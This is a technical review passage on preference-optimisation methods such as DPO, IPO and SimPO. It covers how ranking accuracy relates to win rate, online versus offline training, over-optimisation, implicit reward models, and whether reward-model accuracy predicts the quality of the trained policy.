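All three remedies prevented the drop in refusals, and filtering raised refusal rates more than the likelihood term did. Yet after filtering, the chosen responses still lost a lot of log-probability. Their likelihood is therefore a poor guide to whether the model refuses. (It is unclear whether the averages for the filtered runs cover only the pairs kept or all the original ones.)

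Filtering discarded 95% of the data, and keeping more than about 15% brought the problem back. Razin and colleagues leave open whether filtering would help with general instruction following. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that pairs unsuited to a margin-based loss may still contain useful information, which filtering would discard.

To weaken the squeezing effect, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned the model on both the chosen and rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely. This made the model slightly worse at first, winning 47% of comparisons against the ordinary pipeline when ChatGPT was the judge. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude.

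#### Using rating gaps

A preference label does not reveal whether both responses are good, both are bad, or only one is good. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, argue that a model should imitate both responses if they are good and forget both if they are bad. They add the rating gap, an estimate of how much better the chosen response is. Their RDPO loss is

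−log σ( reward margin − (β/β₁) · rating gap )

The constant β₁ is smaller when the ratings are more trustworthy. When the rating gap is larger, a larger margin is needed to reach the same loss. A variant, ML-RDPO, instead adds a squared error that grows as the margin moves away from the rating gap, so training is less likely to widen the margin without limit.

RDPO had the highest average win rates against the reference model across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. ML-RDPO came second, ahead of DPO, IPO and SimPO. However, RDPO needs a rating gap for every pair, while ML-RDPO can take its ratings and preferences from different data.

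But a rating gap is also only a difference between two responses. Responses rated 9 and 8 have the same gap as responses rated 2 and 1, so the loss still cannot train the model to imitate the first pair and forget the second. In the three-outcome example, RDPO and ML-RDPO would each assign the same loss whether both responses become less probable or the chosen one becomes more probable, so better win rates from these methods don't show that they have solved displacement.

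## Ranking accuracy and win rate during training

A pairwise loss can keep falling while probability moves to responses outside the data, so a model may get better at ranking its training pairs without writing better text. Finding out whether and when this happens requires measuring ranking accuracy and win rate on the same models throughout training.

### Checkpoints from one DPO run

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy and win rate while training Pythia 2.8B with DPO on HH-RLHF, from the first step to the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. At each checkpoint, the model answered 500 prompts from the training data, and GPT-4, acting as AlpacaEval's automatic judge, compared the answers with those of the reference model. Chen and colleagues plotted both measures against how far the model's weights had moved from their starting values.

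At first, ranking accuracy and win rate both rose. Once the model had moved a certain distance from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising modestly while the win rate fell. The loss was still declining on both training and test data, so this was not ordinary overfitting. Most developers keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which here would have been a model whose win rate had already fallen from its peak.

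The later divergence between ranking accuracy and win rate is better evidence than their early correlation, because many measurements change steadily at the start of training and can easily correlate without being closely related. The experiment covers only one model and one dataset, and a win rate based on 500 comparisons has a standard error of about two percentage points.

Deng and colleagues cite this result as showing that ranking accuracy predicts performance within a certain range of KL divergence. But Chen and colleagues measured distance in the weights, and a small change in weights can alter a model's outputs a lot or hardly at all. Chen and colleagues' plots therefore don't show how large the KL divergence can get before ranking accuracy stops being a reliable predictor of performance.

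### Runs with a stronger or weaker reference term

Chen and colleagues also changed how much the reference model counts. Their modified loss multiplies the reference model's log-ratio c, the number of nats by which it favours the rejected response, by a constant γ (unrelated to SimPO's target margin):

−log σ( β · ( gap under the policy + γ · c ) )

With γ = 1, this is ordinary DPO. With γ = 0, the reference model disappears from the loss, and values above 1 give it more influence than DPO does. A wrongly ranked pair becomes correctly ranked when its loss falls to −log σ(βγc), so a smaller γ makes a wrong ranking easier to correct. The table shows this for a pair with c = 20 and β = 0.1.

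| γ | Loss at the start | Gradient weight at the start | Loss at which the order becomes correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.127 | 0.88 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 1.313 | 0.73 | 0.313 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.127 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 | 0.018 |

If the reference model instead ranks the pair correctly by 20 nats, the starting weight rises from 0.12 at γ = 0 to 0.88 at γ = 2. A small γ therefore concentrates training on pairs the reference model misranks, and a large γ on pairs it already ranks correctly.

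Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B for five epochs at each of nine values of γ from 0 to 2, and measured the best model for each value. Accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction only for γ of 1.25 or more, which covers four of the nine models and excludes ordinary DPO. When they ordered the models by how far their weights had moved from the reference model, accuracy and win rate again rose together only near the reference model.

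They suspect that once the model is far from its starting point, pushing the reward margin further damages the writing ability it learned in pretraining. Neither experiment tests this directly, and distance may not be the only cause, because changing γ also changes which pairs the model learns from. In the sweep of SimPO's target margin, though, accuracy also kept rising after the win rate had peaked.

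### Online and offline training with the same loss

DPO normally trains offline, on a fixed set of pairs. In online training, the policy generates new pairs as it learns, and another model labels them. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind compared the two approaches in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, keeping everything else as equal as possible. They used four datasets: OpenAI's summarisation data, Anthropic's helpfulness data, Anthropic's harmlessness data, and side-by-side comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on chatbot answers.

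Each dataset had its own preference model with 11 billion parameters, which relabelled all the pairs, and these labels counted as the ground truth. The offline policies learned directly from the relabelled pairs. For the online policies, a smaller preference model learned from the same pairs and then labelled the responses that the policy generated. The policies and the smaller preference model were T5X models from Google with 770 million parameters each. All policies started from the same kind of fine-tuned model and minimised the IPO loss, which is lowest when the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected responses exceeds the reference model's gap by a fixed amount.

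Online training therefore got ground-truth information only from the pairs that offline training also used. The two approaches differed in where the training responses came from. The 11B model judged quality by comparing each policy's answers to 2,048 prompts with those of a strong opponent, a policy trained online with the 11B model as the labeller.

At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally won more often than the offline ones, and their best win rates were higher on all four datasets. The gap was larger on summarisation and helpfulness than on the other two. Tang and colleagues pooled the offline results over several learning rates, values of β and training lengths but used one fixed setting for online training, so better tuning doesn't explain the online policies' advantage.

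#### Accuracy went the other way

The offline policies learned to rank the dataset's pairs with 60% to 70% accuracy, up from chance, while the online policies stayed near or slightly below 50%. Tang and colleagues estimated these figures from 256 pairs at a time, which gives a standard error of about three points, so the online policies were hardly distinguishable from chance. Among the offline policies alone, accuracy and win rate showed little correlation, so training them to classify the pairs better would probably not have improved their text much.

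The accuracies Tang and colleagues report are implicit reward accuracies. To classify a pair, they took the policy's difference in log-probability between the two responses and subtracted the starting model's difference. The sign of the result shows which response has the higher implicit reward. These accuracies are not comparable with Chen and colleagues' finding that most models score below 60%, which concerns plain likelihoods, and they do not measure how often the online policies assigned the chosen response a higher likelihood than the rejected one.

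#### The shuffled-data control

Online training might outperform offline training because the policy trains on a wider variety of responses than the offline dataset contains. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and used them as an offline dataset. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from small numerical differences due to hardware, because the same starting model trains on the same batches. They then shuffled the pairs and trained again.

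The shuffled data contained the same responses and labels as the online data, but on most of the datasets the policy trained on it did little better than one trained on the original pairs. Variety alone does not explain the lead of online training, though it may explain much of the lead on the Chatbot Arena data, where shuffled training came close to online training. A little shuffling did no harm, and results worsened only when the order became much more random. Performance seems to depend on keeping each batch roughly close to what the policy would currently write.

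Tang and colleagues also trained offline policies on new pairs sampled from the finished online policies, which wrote much better answers than those in the original data. The resulting policies were only slightly better than the starting model. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model, so how close the responses were to the policy's own text mattered more than how good they were.

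When Tang and colleagues replaced the IPO loss with one that simply imitates the better of two responses, online training kept its lead on two of three datasets, but training on the shuffled data did about as well as online training. The variety of the responses therefore explains much more of the difference with this loss than with IPO. The gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed only slowly with larger policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters.

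#### A moving target

Tang and colleagues attribute the online policies' low accuracy to training pairs that keep changing. Once a policy starts to favour the better response in a batch, it generates different responses, so the next batch contains different pairs. A summarising model, for instance, might first learn to include the main point of a text. Its later pairs would then differ in finer details such as wording. The model would no longer train on pairs of old summaries that both miss the point, so its probabilities for them could drift in either direction.

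Each step of online training moves probability towards better responses among those the policy currently writes. Offline training lacks this feedback. It improves the ordering of a fixed set of pairs, and any improvement in the generated text is less direct. This explanation fits the shuffled-data control, but Tang and colleagues did not test it separately, for example by tracking how a policy's ranking of early pairs changed during online training.

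### Over-optimisation without a reward model

In these experiments, win rates for both kinds of training first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Researchers attribute such a decline in RLHF to over-optimisation, in which the policy learns to exploit errors in the reward model, so its measured reward rises while its true quality falls. The same decline occurs in DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit.

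Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues studied this decline in DPO, IPO and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β for each method. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset at the end of one epoch and at four earlier checkpoints.

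Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With a weak KL constraint, most of the 6.9B runs peaked within the first quarter of the epoch. The 1B models declined almost immediately, while the largest models were less prone to this decline. IPO was more robust than the other two methods. Penalizing length changed the shape of the win-rate curves but did not prevent the decline.

The researchers fitted the win rates with a formula from earlier work on RLHF:

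d · ( a − b · log d ), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

The constants a and b come from the data. The curve peaks where its derivative is zero, at d = exp(a/b − 1). The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well as the formula. The data therefore support a curve that rises and then falls, but they don't favor this formula over a quadratic in d.

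Training statistics also didn't show which models were good. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between implicit reward accuracy and win rate for DPO and SLiC. They found a weak positive correlation for IPO, but only because larger models both classified pairs better and wrote better summaries. The correlation disappeared among models of the same size. The loss was no more informative, unlike in pretraining, where a lower loss usually goes with a better model.

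Their explanation is that a pairwise loss leaves the probabilities of responses outside the data free to change. In their simplest example, the data compare two responses twice, and each wins once. If the reference model gives both the same probability, a policy can minimise DPO's loss while giving both the same negligible probability and putting nearly all the rest on a third response that no rater saw. In a small simulation with a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. This shows that over-optimisation can arise without any quirk of language models.

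### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer comparisons of training methods more often find that models that rank responses better also write better text, at least roughly. Haldar and colleagues report this for f-RPO, their method for learning from ranked lists. They tested two versions against two other list-based methods. One version measures the difference between higher-ranked and lower-ranked responses with reverse KL, the other with total variation. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 1.5B. Accuracy is calculated from the average log-probability per token. GPT-4.1 mini judged each model's answers to 805 prompts against those of the untrained base model.

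| Training | Pairs ranked correctly | Win rate against the base model |
|---|---|---|
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 56.6% | 70.1% |
| f-RPO, total variation | 55.4% | 81.2% |
| PL-DPO | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| Mallows-RCPO | 51.9% | 58.8% |

Both versions of f-RPO ranked more pairs correctly than the other methods and won more often. They also had the two highest win rates on a Gemma model and two Llama models. But on Qwen, the version that ranked best had a win rate 11 points lower than the other version, a difference much too large to be noise. So ranking accuracy can be used to separate the stronger pair of methods from the weaker pair, but not to identify the best method.

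Starting from base models also makes agreement between ranking accuracy and win rate easier to find. These models had no instruction tuning, so any training that teaches them to answer a request properly will raise their win rate. The win rates are also not corrected for length, although the judge was told not to favour longer answers.

Deng and colleagues' results are also mixed. Accuracy and win rate rose and fell together when they varied β, but in their comparison of methods, higher accuracy sometimes came with a lower win rate. The table gives average accuracy on RM-Bench and length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for two of their four starting models. α-DPO, one of the methods, adapts its target margin to each pair.

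| Training | Mistral 7B Base: accuracy | Win rate | Llama 3 8B Instruct: accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.8% | 15.1% | 53.4% | 40.3% |
| SimPO | 56.5% | 21.5% | 55.7% | 44.7% |
| α-DPO | 58.4% | 17.2% | 55.0% | 46.6% |
| AMaPO | 58.1% | 24.3% | 56.5% | 46.1% |

DPO has the lowest ranking accuracy and the lowest win rate on both Mistral and Llama. On Mistral, α-DPO has the highest ranking accuracy but a lower win rate than SimPO. On Llama, it has a lower ranking accuracy than SimPO but the highest win rate. A large improvement in ranking accuracy is some evidence of better text, but a difference of one or two points between good methods is not.

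### Distance, the type of accuracy and the responses scored

A short calculation helps to reconcile these results. Let p(y) be the probability that the judge prefers response y to the comparison model's answer, and let w(y) be the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. Draw two responses, y and y′, independently from the reference model. Then

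win rate of the policy − win rate of the reference model = ½ · the average of ( w(y) − w(y′) ) · ( p(y) − p(y′) )

The policy's win rate is the average of p over its own responses, which equals the average of w · p over the reference model's responses. Since w averages 1 over those responses, the policy's win rate minus the reference model's is the covariance of w and p. The right-hand side is that covariance written another way.

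A higher w means a higher implicit reward, so a pair adds to the win rate when the implicit reward ranks its two responses in the same order as the judge, and subtracts from it when the order is wrong. This links accuracy to win rate, but the link holds for pairs drawn from the reference model, and the win rate weights each pair by how much the two responses differ in w and p, while accuracy counts every pair equally.

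#### Distance from the reference model

When the policy is close to the reference model, all the ratios w are close to 1 and no small group of pairs dominates the average. When it is further away, a few responses have very large ratios. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, log w averages 10 over the policy's responses, and a response with that value is about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. A dataset of a few thousand pairs sampled from the reference model may contain nothing like the text the policy now generates.

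The following example shows how accuracy and win rate can then separate. Suppose a judge prefers response A to the comparison model's answer 60% of the time, B 40% of the time and C 10% of the time. The dataset contains only the pair A and B, with A as the chosen response. C is rare at first, but the model's parameters tie it closely to A. For each unit by which the reward margin between A and B grows, let A's probability grow by a factor of e^0.5, B's shrink by the same factor and C's grow by a factor of e², before rescaling so that the three add up to one. With β = 1, this gives:

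| Reward margin | Loss | A | B | C | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 49.9% | 50.0% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 0.313 | 72.6% | 26.8% | 0.7% | 54.3% |
| 2 | 0.127 | 85.0% | 11.5% | 3.4% | 56.0% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 54.7% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 37.7% |
| 6 | 0.002 | 5.8% | <0.1% | 94.2% | 12.9% |

The loss falls throughout, and the policy ranks A above B from the second row on. The win rate rises only until C dominates the policy's output. Test loss would not reveal the problem if the test pairs, like the training pairs, contained no responses similar to C.

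#### Which accuracy

The calculation uses the implicit reward, whereas Chen and colleagues used the plain likelihood. The two accuracies are related, because a pair can move from the wrong order to the right one only if the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, which also gives it the higher implicit reward. A rise in ranking accuracy near the reference model is therefore a sign that the model is moving in the right direction. But the model can also move in that direction without ranking accuracy rising, since the chosen response can gain on the rejected one without overtaking it.

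Some evaluations mix the two measures. *AgenticGen* (2026), on a system that produces video advertisements, reports that DPO raised average preference accuracy from 50.2% to 57.4%. The first figure is based on the model's likelihoods and the second on implicit rewards, which are all zero before DPO and so cannot rank responses at that stage. The seven-point difference therefore combines an effect of training with a change of measure, and the likelihood ranking may have improved by much less.

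#### Whose responses

Accuracy on fixed pairs also becomes less relevant as the policy's own text changes. Tang and colleagues' online policies could write better answers while ranking the old pairs no better than chance, because they had improved on responses that the old pairs did not contain. Haldar and colleagues scored responses from instruction-tuned models, which base models may come to resemble during training. That could be one reason ranking and win rate agreed better in their experiments, though they did not test it.

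Measuring ranking accuracy on pairs of the policy's own responses would keep the test up to date, but it does not restore the link with win rate. Tang and colleagues found that none of their policies, including the online ones, ranked such pairs significantly better than chance. They take this as a sign that all the policies were far from the theoretical optimum, which would rank its own responses correctly. A policy that cannot rank its own responses can still have a high win rate if nearly all of them are better than the comparison model's.

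## How well a trained policy works as a reward model

A DPO policy and its reference model together define an implicit reward that can score any response to any prompt, so they also work as a reward model. Researchers compare them with explicit reward models, which are trained separately for RLHF.

Iterative DPO can use these scores to label new training pairs. Each round, developers sample several responses per prompt from the current policy, score them, pair the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, and run DPO on the new pairs. If they score responses with the policy's own implicit reward, they need no other labeller, but any new pair it ranks wrongly gets the wrong training label.

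*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) also treats ranking accuracy as a sign of how close the policy is to optimal. A policy that misranks pairs is not optimal, because the implicit reward of an exactly optimal policy equals the true reward plus a constant for each prompt. But Tang and colleagues' comparison of online and offline policies showed that high accuracy on fixed pairs does not mean that a policy writes well.

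### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

Lin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. They trained each one on UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena conversations, then tested it on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets. The table gives the range over the nine combinations of model and training data.

| Test pairs | Implicit reward | Explicit reward model |
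|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as in training | 70.7–81.7% | 70.8–82.5% |
| Five other datasets, averaged | 59.2–67.7% | 62.2–69.2% |

On familiar data, the implicit rewards and explicit models did about equally well, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On unfamiliar data, the explicit model was ahead in over 90%. Across five distribution shifts, the implicit reward was less accurate by 3% on average and 7% at most. Changing the dataset made a larger difference than this gap. Accuracy fell from familiar to unfamiliar pairs by an average of about 13 points for the implicit rewards and 10 for the explicit models.

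Two further tests with Gemma 2B each changed one thing. One kept the prompts but used new responses from Llama 3 8B models, and the other moved from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles. The implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit model in both. On the benchmark *RewardBench* (2024), Gemma 2B's implicit reward scored higher than the explicit model after training on the Chatbot Arena data (60.1% to 56.3%), but lower after training on HH-RLHF (61.6% to 68.5%).

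### Judging without being able to generate

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause of this gap. The two kinds of reward model can start from the same network and use the same data and loss. They differ only in how they compute the reward. The explicit model multiplies h(x, y), the hidden embedding of the prompt and the whole response, by a learned vector u:

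explicit reward = u · h(x, y)

The implicit reward instead adds up the log-probabilities of the individual tokens and subtracts the reference model's total.

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can recognise correct answers without being able to produce them. Earlier papers had suggested that these models do worse because they must learn to do both, since raising the reward of a correct answer also raises its probability. Suppose a policy multiplies the reference probability of every correct answer by exp(δ/β) and then rescales all probabilities to add up to one. Every correct answer then has an implicit reward exactly δ higher than every incorrect one, so the ranking is perfect. But the total probability of correct answers has grown by a factor of at most exp(δ/β), which is about 22,000 for δ = 1 and β = 0.1. If that total was 10⁻²⁰ under the reference model, the policy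 will still practically never write a correct answer.

The proof shows that such a policy exists, but not that training finds it. One experiment tested this by training Pythia 1B to find Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The training set had 1,000 graphs with ten points each. On 200 new graphs, the implicit reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward model. But the policy behind the implicit reward produced no valid routes, even for the training graphs.

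### Reliance on particular tokens

The explanation that Razin and colleagues support concerns what one training step on a pair does to the reward of some other response. Their analysis holds the hidden embeddings fixed. For an explicit model, the change is then proportional to

h(other response) · ( h(chosen) − h(rejected) )

Hidden embeddings partly encode meaning, so a response that means the same as the chosen one tends to gain reward even if the two share no words.

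For an implicit reward, the change is a sum over all pairs of token positions, one in the other response and one in the training response. Each term contains a product of embeddings, as above, but multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the tokens themselves:

coefficient = (1 if the tokens are identical, otherwise 0) − a − b + s

Here a is the probability of the other response's token in the training context, b is the probability of the training token in the other context, and s is the sum over the vocabulary of each token's probability in one context times its probability in the other. If both contexts give "yes" a probability of 0.5, "sure" 0.4 and a third token 0.1, then s is 0.42. When the chosen response has "yes", the coefficient is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.42 if the other response also has "yes", and −0.4 − 0.5 + 0.42 = −0.48 if it has "sure". When the embeddings are similar,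 this part of the update therefore lowers the reward of a near-synonym, because the two words are alternatives for the same position in the text.

In the simplest case, where every response is a single token, an implicit reward provably has an accuracy of exactly 50% on tokens missing from the training pairs. DPO's gradient in this case changes only the output vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens, so the log-probability gap between any two unseen tokens stays the same and their implicit rewards stay tied. An explicit reward model can rank unseen tokens correctly if their embeddings separate good answers from bad ones in the same direction as the training data.

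### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

A small experiment tested the prediction with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The chosen responses expressed agreement ("A truthful reply is yes") and the rejected ones expressed disagreement ("My judgement: never"). After training, both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. On reworded responses, such as "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit reward models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit ones ranked about 2% of pairs correctly.

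At 2% accuracy, the implicit rewards ranked almost every pair backwards. Not knowing the new words would not produce this result. The choice of wording may be part of the reason, because two of the four original rejected responses begin with "My", and so do both of the reworded chosen ones. If training made "My" a less likely opening, it would lower the implicit rewards of these correct answers. The rewards would still depend on particular tokens, but other paraphrases might give a less extreme accuracy.

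Razin and colleagues then trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs. GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated the test responses. The table gives average accuracies.

| Test set | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
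| *RewardBench*, mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| *RewardBench*, code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The explicit models are more accurate than the implicit rewards on all four versions of UltraFeedback, but rewording the responses did not hurt the implicit rewards more. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both kinds by between 6 and 7 points, and translation into French lowered it by 10.7 points for the explicit models and only 3.0 for the implicit rewards. Most of the gap was already there on the original test responses. Razin and colleagues argue that these responses are also a change of wording, since they resemble the training responses in meaning but consist of different tokens. This is plausible, but relying on it makes the chat results weaker evidence for their explanation than the small experiment is.

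The contrast was sharper after training on 1,000 mathematics pairs from RewardMATH. Explicit reward models and implicit rewards both scored 97% on held-out pairs from that dataset, but on the mathematics pairs in *RewardBench*, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit rewards 51.5%. The chosen answers there are reference solutions and the rejected ones are model outputs, so a reward model could also tell them apart by style. On code, the implicit rewards were again ahead, 74.0% to 60.4%. The token account does not explain why they do better on some new subjects, and the researchers leave that question open.

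The experiments ruled out some other causes. The gap remained when the explicit model averaged the embeddings of all the response's tokens, and when the implicit reward had no reference model. A third kind of reward model asks the language model whether an answer is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. It scored 66.7% on the paraphrased pairs, close to the explicit models. The weakness therefore appears when the reward is the probability of the response's own tokens, not whenever a reward uses token probabilities.

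The amount of data may also matter. Lin and colleagues trained on far more pairs, about 100,000 for UltraFeedback, and found almost no gap on familiar data. With more pairs, fewer of the words in a test response are new, so a method that depends on particular tokens is at less of a disadvantage.

### Results on reward model benchmarks

Not all public benchmarks favour explicit reward models over DPO models. *RM-Bench* (2024), whose pairs separate content from style, compared 13B Tulu models of both kinds trained on the same four datasets. It also scored the DPO models by likelihood alone, without the reference model.

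| Training data | DPO policy without reference model | Explicit reward model | DPO policy with reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 54.4% | 60.1% | 62.1% |
| StackExchange | 53.6% | 56.9% | 59.9% |
| Nectar | 44.6% | 54.1% | 58.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 47.8% | 52.2% | 57.5% |

The implicit reward beat the explicit model on every dataset. One possible reason is that two of the benchmark's four subjects are mathematics and code, where implicit rewards trained on chat data also did well in experiments by Razin and colleagues. The first and last columns give results for the same policies on the same pairs, and the implicit reward is 6 to 14 points more accurate than the likelihood. So a policy can learn a good deal about which responses are better even when its plain likelihoods rank them no better than chance.

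*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) provides more recent figures for a different skill, matching a response to what a particular user wants. Each of the 1,097 test items has four responses in different styles, each paired with a prompt for which it is the best of the four. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery is paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one with a request to explain the term to teenagers.

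| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Best of four identified |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 25% |
| Tulu 3 8B DPO (implicit) | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Tulu 3 8B RM (explicit) | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B (explicit) | 70.0% | 49.2% |

The fairest comparison is between the two Tulu models, which share a base model and differ by 7 points. The Skywork model's larger lead also reflects a different base model and different training data. Language models wrote all the prompts and responses, and the test mostly covers style, so a low score does not mean a reward model fails to recognise correct or helpful answers.

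The benchmark also rewords each prompt twice and checks whether the order of the four responses stays the same. The two DPO models in the main comparison kept the same order for 56% and 59% of items, within the explicit models' range of 49% to 60%, so implicit rewards were not unusually sensitive to rewording. But stability is weak evidence of quality, since a model that ignored the prompt entirely would always keep the same order.

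### Policies that label their own responses

Lin and colleagues tested how the difference in accuracy affects iterative DPO. Gemma 2B had a length-controlled win rate of 10.1% on AlpacaEval after ordinary DPO. Two further rounds raised it to 13.9% with labels from an explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward.

Self-labelling worked much better in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Its method, DICE, starts from a model already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. It samples 16 responses per prompt, subtracts a length penalty from each response's implicit reward, and takes the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest as rejected. The penalty is set so that chosen and rejected responses have the same average length. Each round also mixes in some of the original pairs, so that the model doesn't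 learn only from its own judgements. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, after DPO | 12.7% | 18.2% |
| Two more rounds on the original pairs | 5.0% | 21.0% |
| Two rounds, model prompted to grade its own responses | 14.1% | 21.8% |
| Two rounds of DICE | 20.7% | 27.6% |

Much of DICE's success comes from its length penalty. In one round on Zephyr without the original pairs, the win rate reached 18.9% with the penalty and 13.3% without it. Without the penalty, the gain was less than one point, similar to what Lin and colleagues got from implicit rewards, and the algorithm they describe has no length penalty. They also took their new prompts from a different collection, while DICE reused UltraFeedback prompts, on which an implicit reward is more likely to be accurate.

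Chen, Liu and colleagues also compared labels for 500 pairs of Zephyr's own responses with GPT-4o's preferences. The implicit reward's labels matched on 69.8% of pairs, compared with 62.4% for an explicit model trained on the same data and 65.6% for another trained on 555,000 pairs. However, the 500 pairs came from the DICE training set, where each pair held the responses rated best and worst out of 16 by the implicit reward, adjusted for length. The implicit reward should be most reliable on such pairs. A fair comparison would test each explicit model on the responses it rated best and worst itself. Still, about 70% of the labels in such a dataset match a strong judge's, which is evidently enough to improve the policy, though the gains did not continue beyond three rounds.

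In a comparison on Mistral 7B, training on labels from the model's implicit rewards worked better than training on its own prompted grades, but worse than training on labels from a strong explicit reward model. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran three rounds of iterative DPO from starting win rates of 10% to 11%. The length-controlled win rate reached 15.9% with the explicit reward model, 14.2% with implicit rewards, and 10.7% with prompted grades. The grades and the implicit rewards disagreed on about half of all pairs, the rate expected by chance. On *RewardBench*, the grades were right only about half the time.

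Zhou and colleagues then added a loss that trains the two signals to agree, and ran DPO only on pairs on which they agreed. The win rate rose to 24.9%, well above the result with the external reward model. Leaving out either the loss or the selection of pairs in the last round lowered it by about two points. The full method also used several grading prompts and a length penalty, which the run with plain implicit rewards lacked, so agreement between the two signals accounts for only part of the ten-point difference between those runs.

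## Reward model accuracy and the quality of the trained policy

Developers choose the reward model for RLHF largely by its accuracy on held-out pairs, because measuring the quality of the policy it produces takes a full training run. Several groups have therefore tested whether accuracy predicts policy quality. They measure the accuracy of multiple reward models on the same pairs, optimise the same starting policy against each one, and correlate accuracy with the quality of the resulting policies.

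Every data point in such a test requires a training run, so most studies have fewer than twenty. The correlation also depends on how much the reward models differ. A sample with a few very bad ones can show a strong correlation even if accuracy is useless for choosing among the good ones.

Many studies also use best-of-N sampling, which takes less compute than reinforcement learning. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The policy's weights don't change, so this tests only whether the reward model can pick a good response from those the policy already generates.

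### Ten reward models and a simulated ground truth

The true reward behind human preferences is unknown, so Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) simulated it in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on about 105,000 preference pairs, flipping a different share of the labels at random for each. Each model in turn served as the ground truth, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes, or proxies, which gave 90 combinations. They measured a proxy's accuracy as the share of *RewardBench* pairs it ranked in the same order as the ground truth model.

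They measured policy quality as the share of the achievable improvement that a policy reached:

( reward after training on the proxy − reward at the start ) / ( reward after training on the ground truth − reward at the start )

The ground truth model supplies all of these rewards. A value of 1 means training on the proxy worked as well as training on the ground truth, and a value below 0 means training on the proxy made the policy worse.

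| Correlation of accuracy with policy quality | Best-of-N (N = 1,280) | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Spearman (ranks only) | 0.75 | 0.61 |

Wen and colleagues call this positive correlation of 0.64 weak, which understates it. But accuracy accounts for only about 41% of the variation in policy quality after PPO, and reward models with similar accuracy led to clearly different policies. The most accurate proxy often did not produce the best policy. Its policy had an average reciprocal rank of 0.52, about the same as if it had always ranked second.

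The 90 combinations reuse the same ten models, so they are much weaker evidence than 90 independent tests. The PPO runs also had no KL penalty, unlike ordinary RLHF. In a further experiment, the Spearman correlation rose from 0.48 without a penalty to 0.67 with a penalty coefficient of 0.05. But the correlation was 0.61 in the main experiment, which used the same reward models and no penalty, so some of that rise may be noise.

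Reward models can differ in more than label noise. When Wen and colleagues varied the amount of training data, accuracy predicted best-of-N results much less well than when they varied the size of the underlying model.

### Which test pairs predict the policy

The correlation also depended on the pairs used to measure accuracy. Pairs of the policy's own responses did not consistently give a higher correlation than the original *RewardBench* pairs. For PPO, the Spearman correlation was 0.65 with responses from the policy's starting model and between 0.53 and 0.60 with responses from three other models. For best-of-N, the original pairs gave the highest correlation.

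The quality of the two responses mattered more than which model had written them. The most informative pairs contained a middling response and a poor one for best-of-N, and a very good response and a middling one for PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because PPO moves the policy further than best-of-N does, so the reward model has to be accurate on responses better than those the policy could write at the start.

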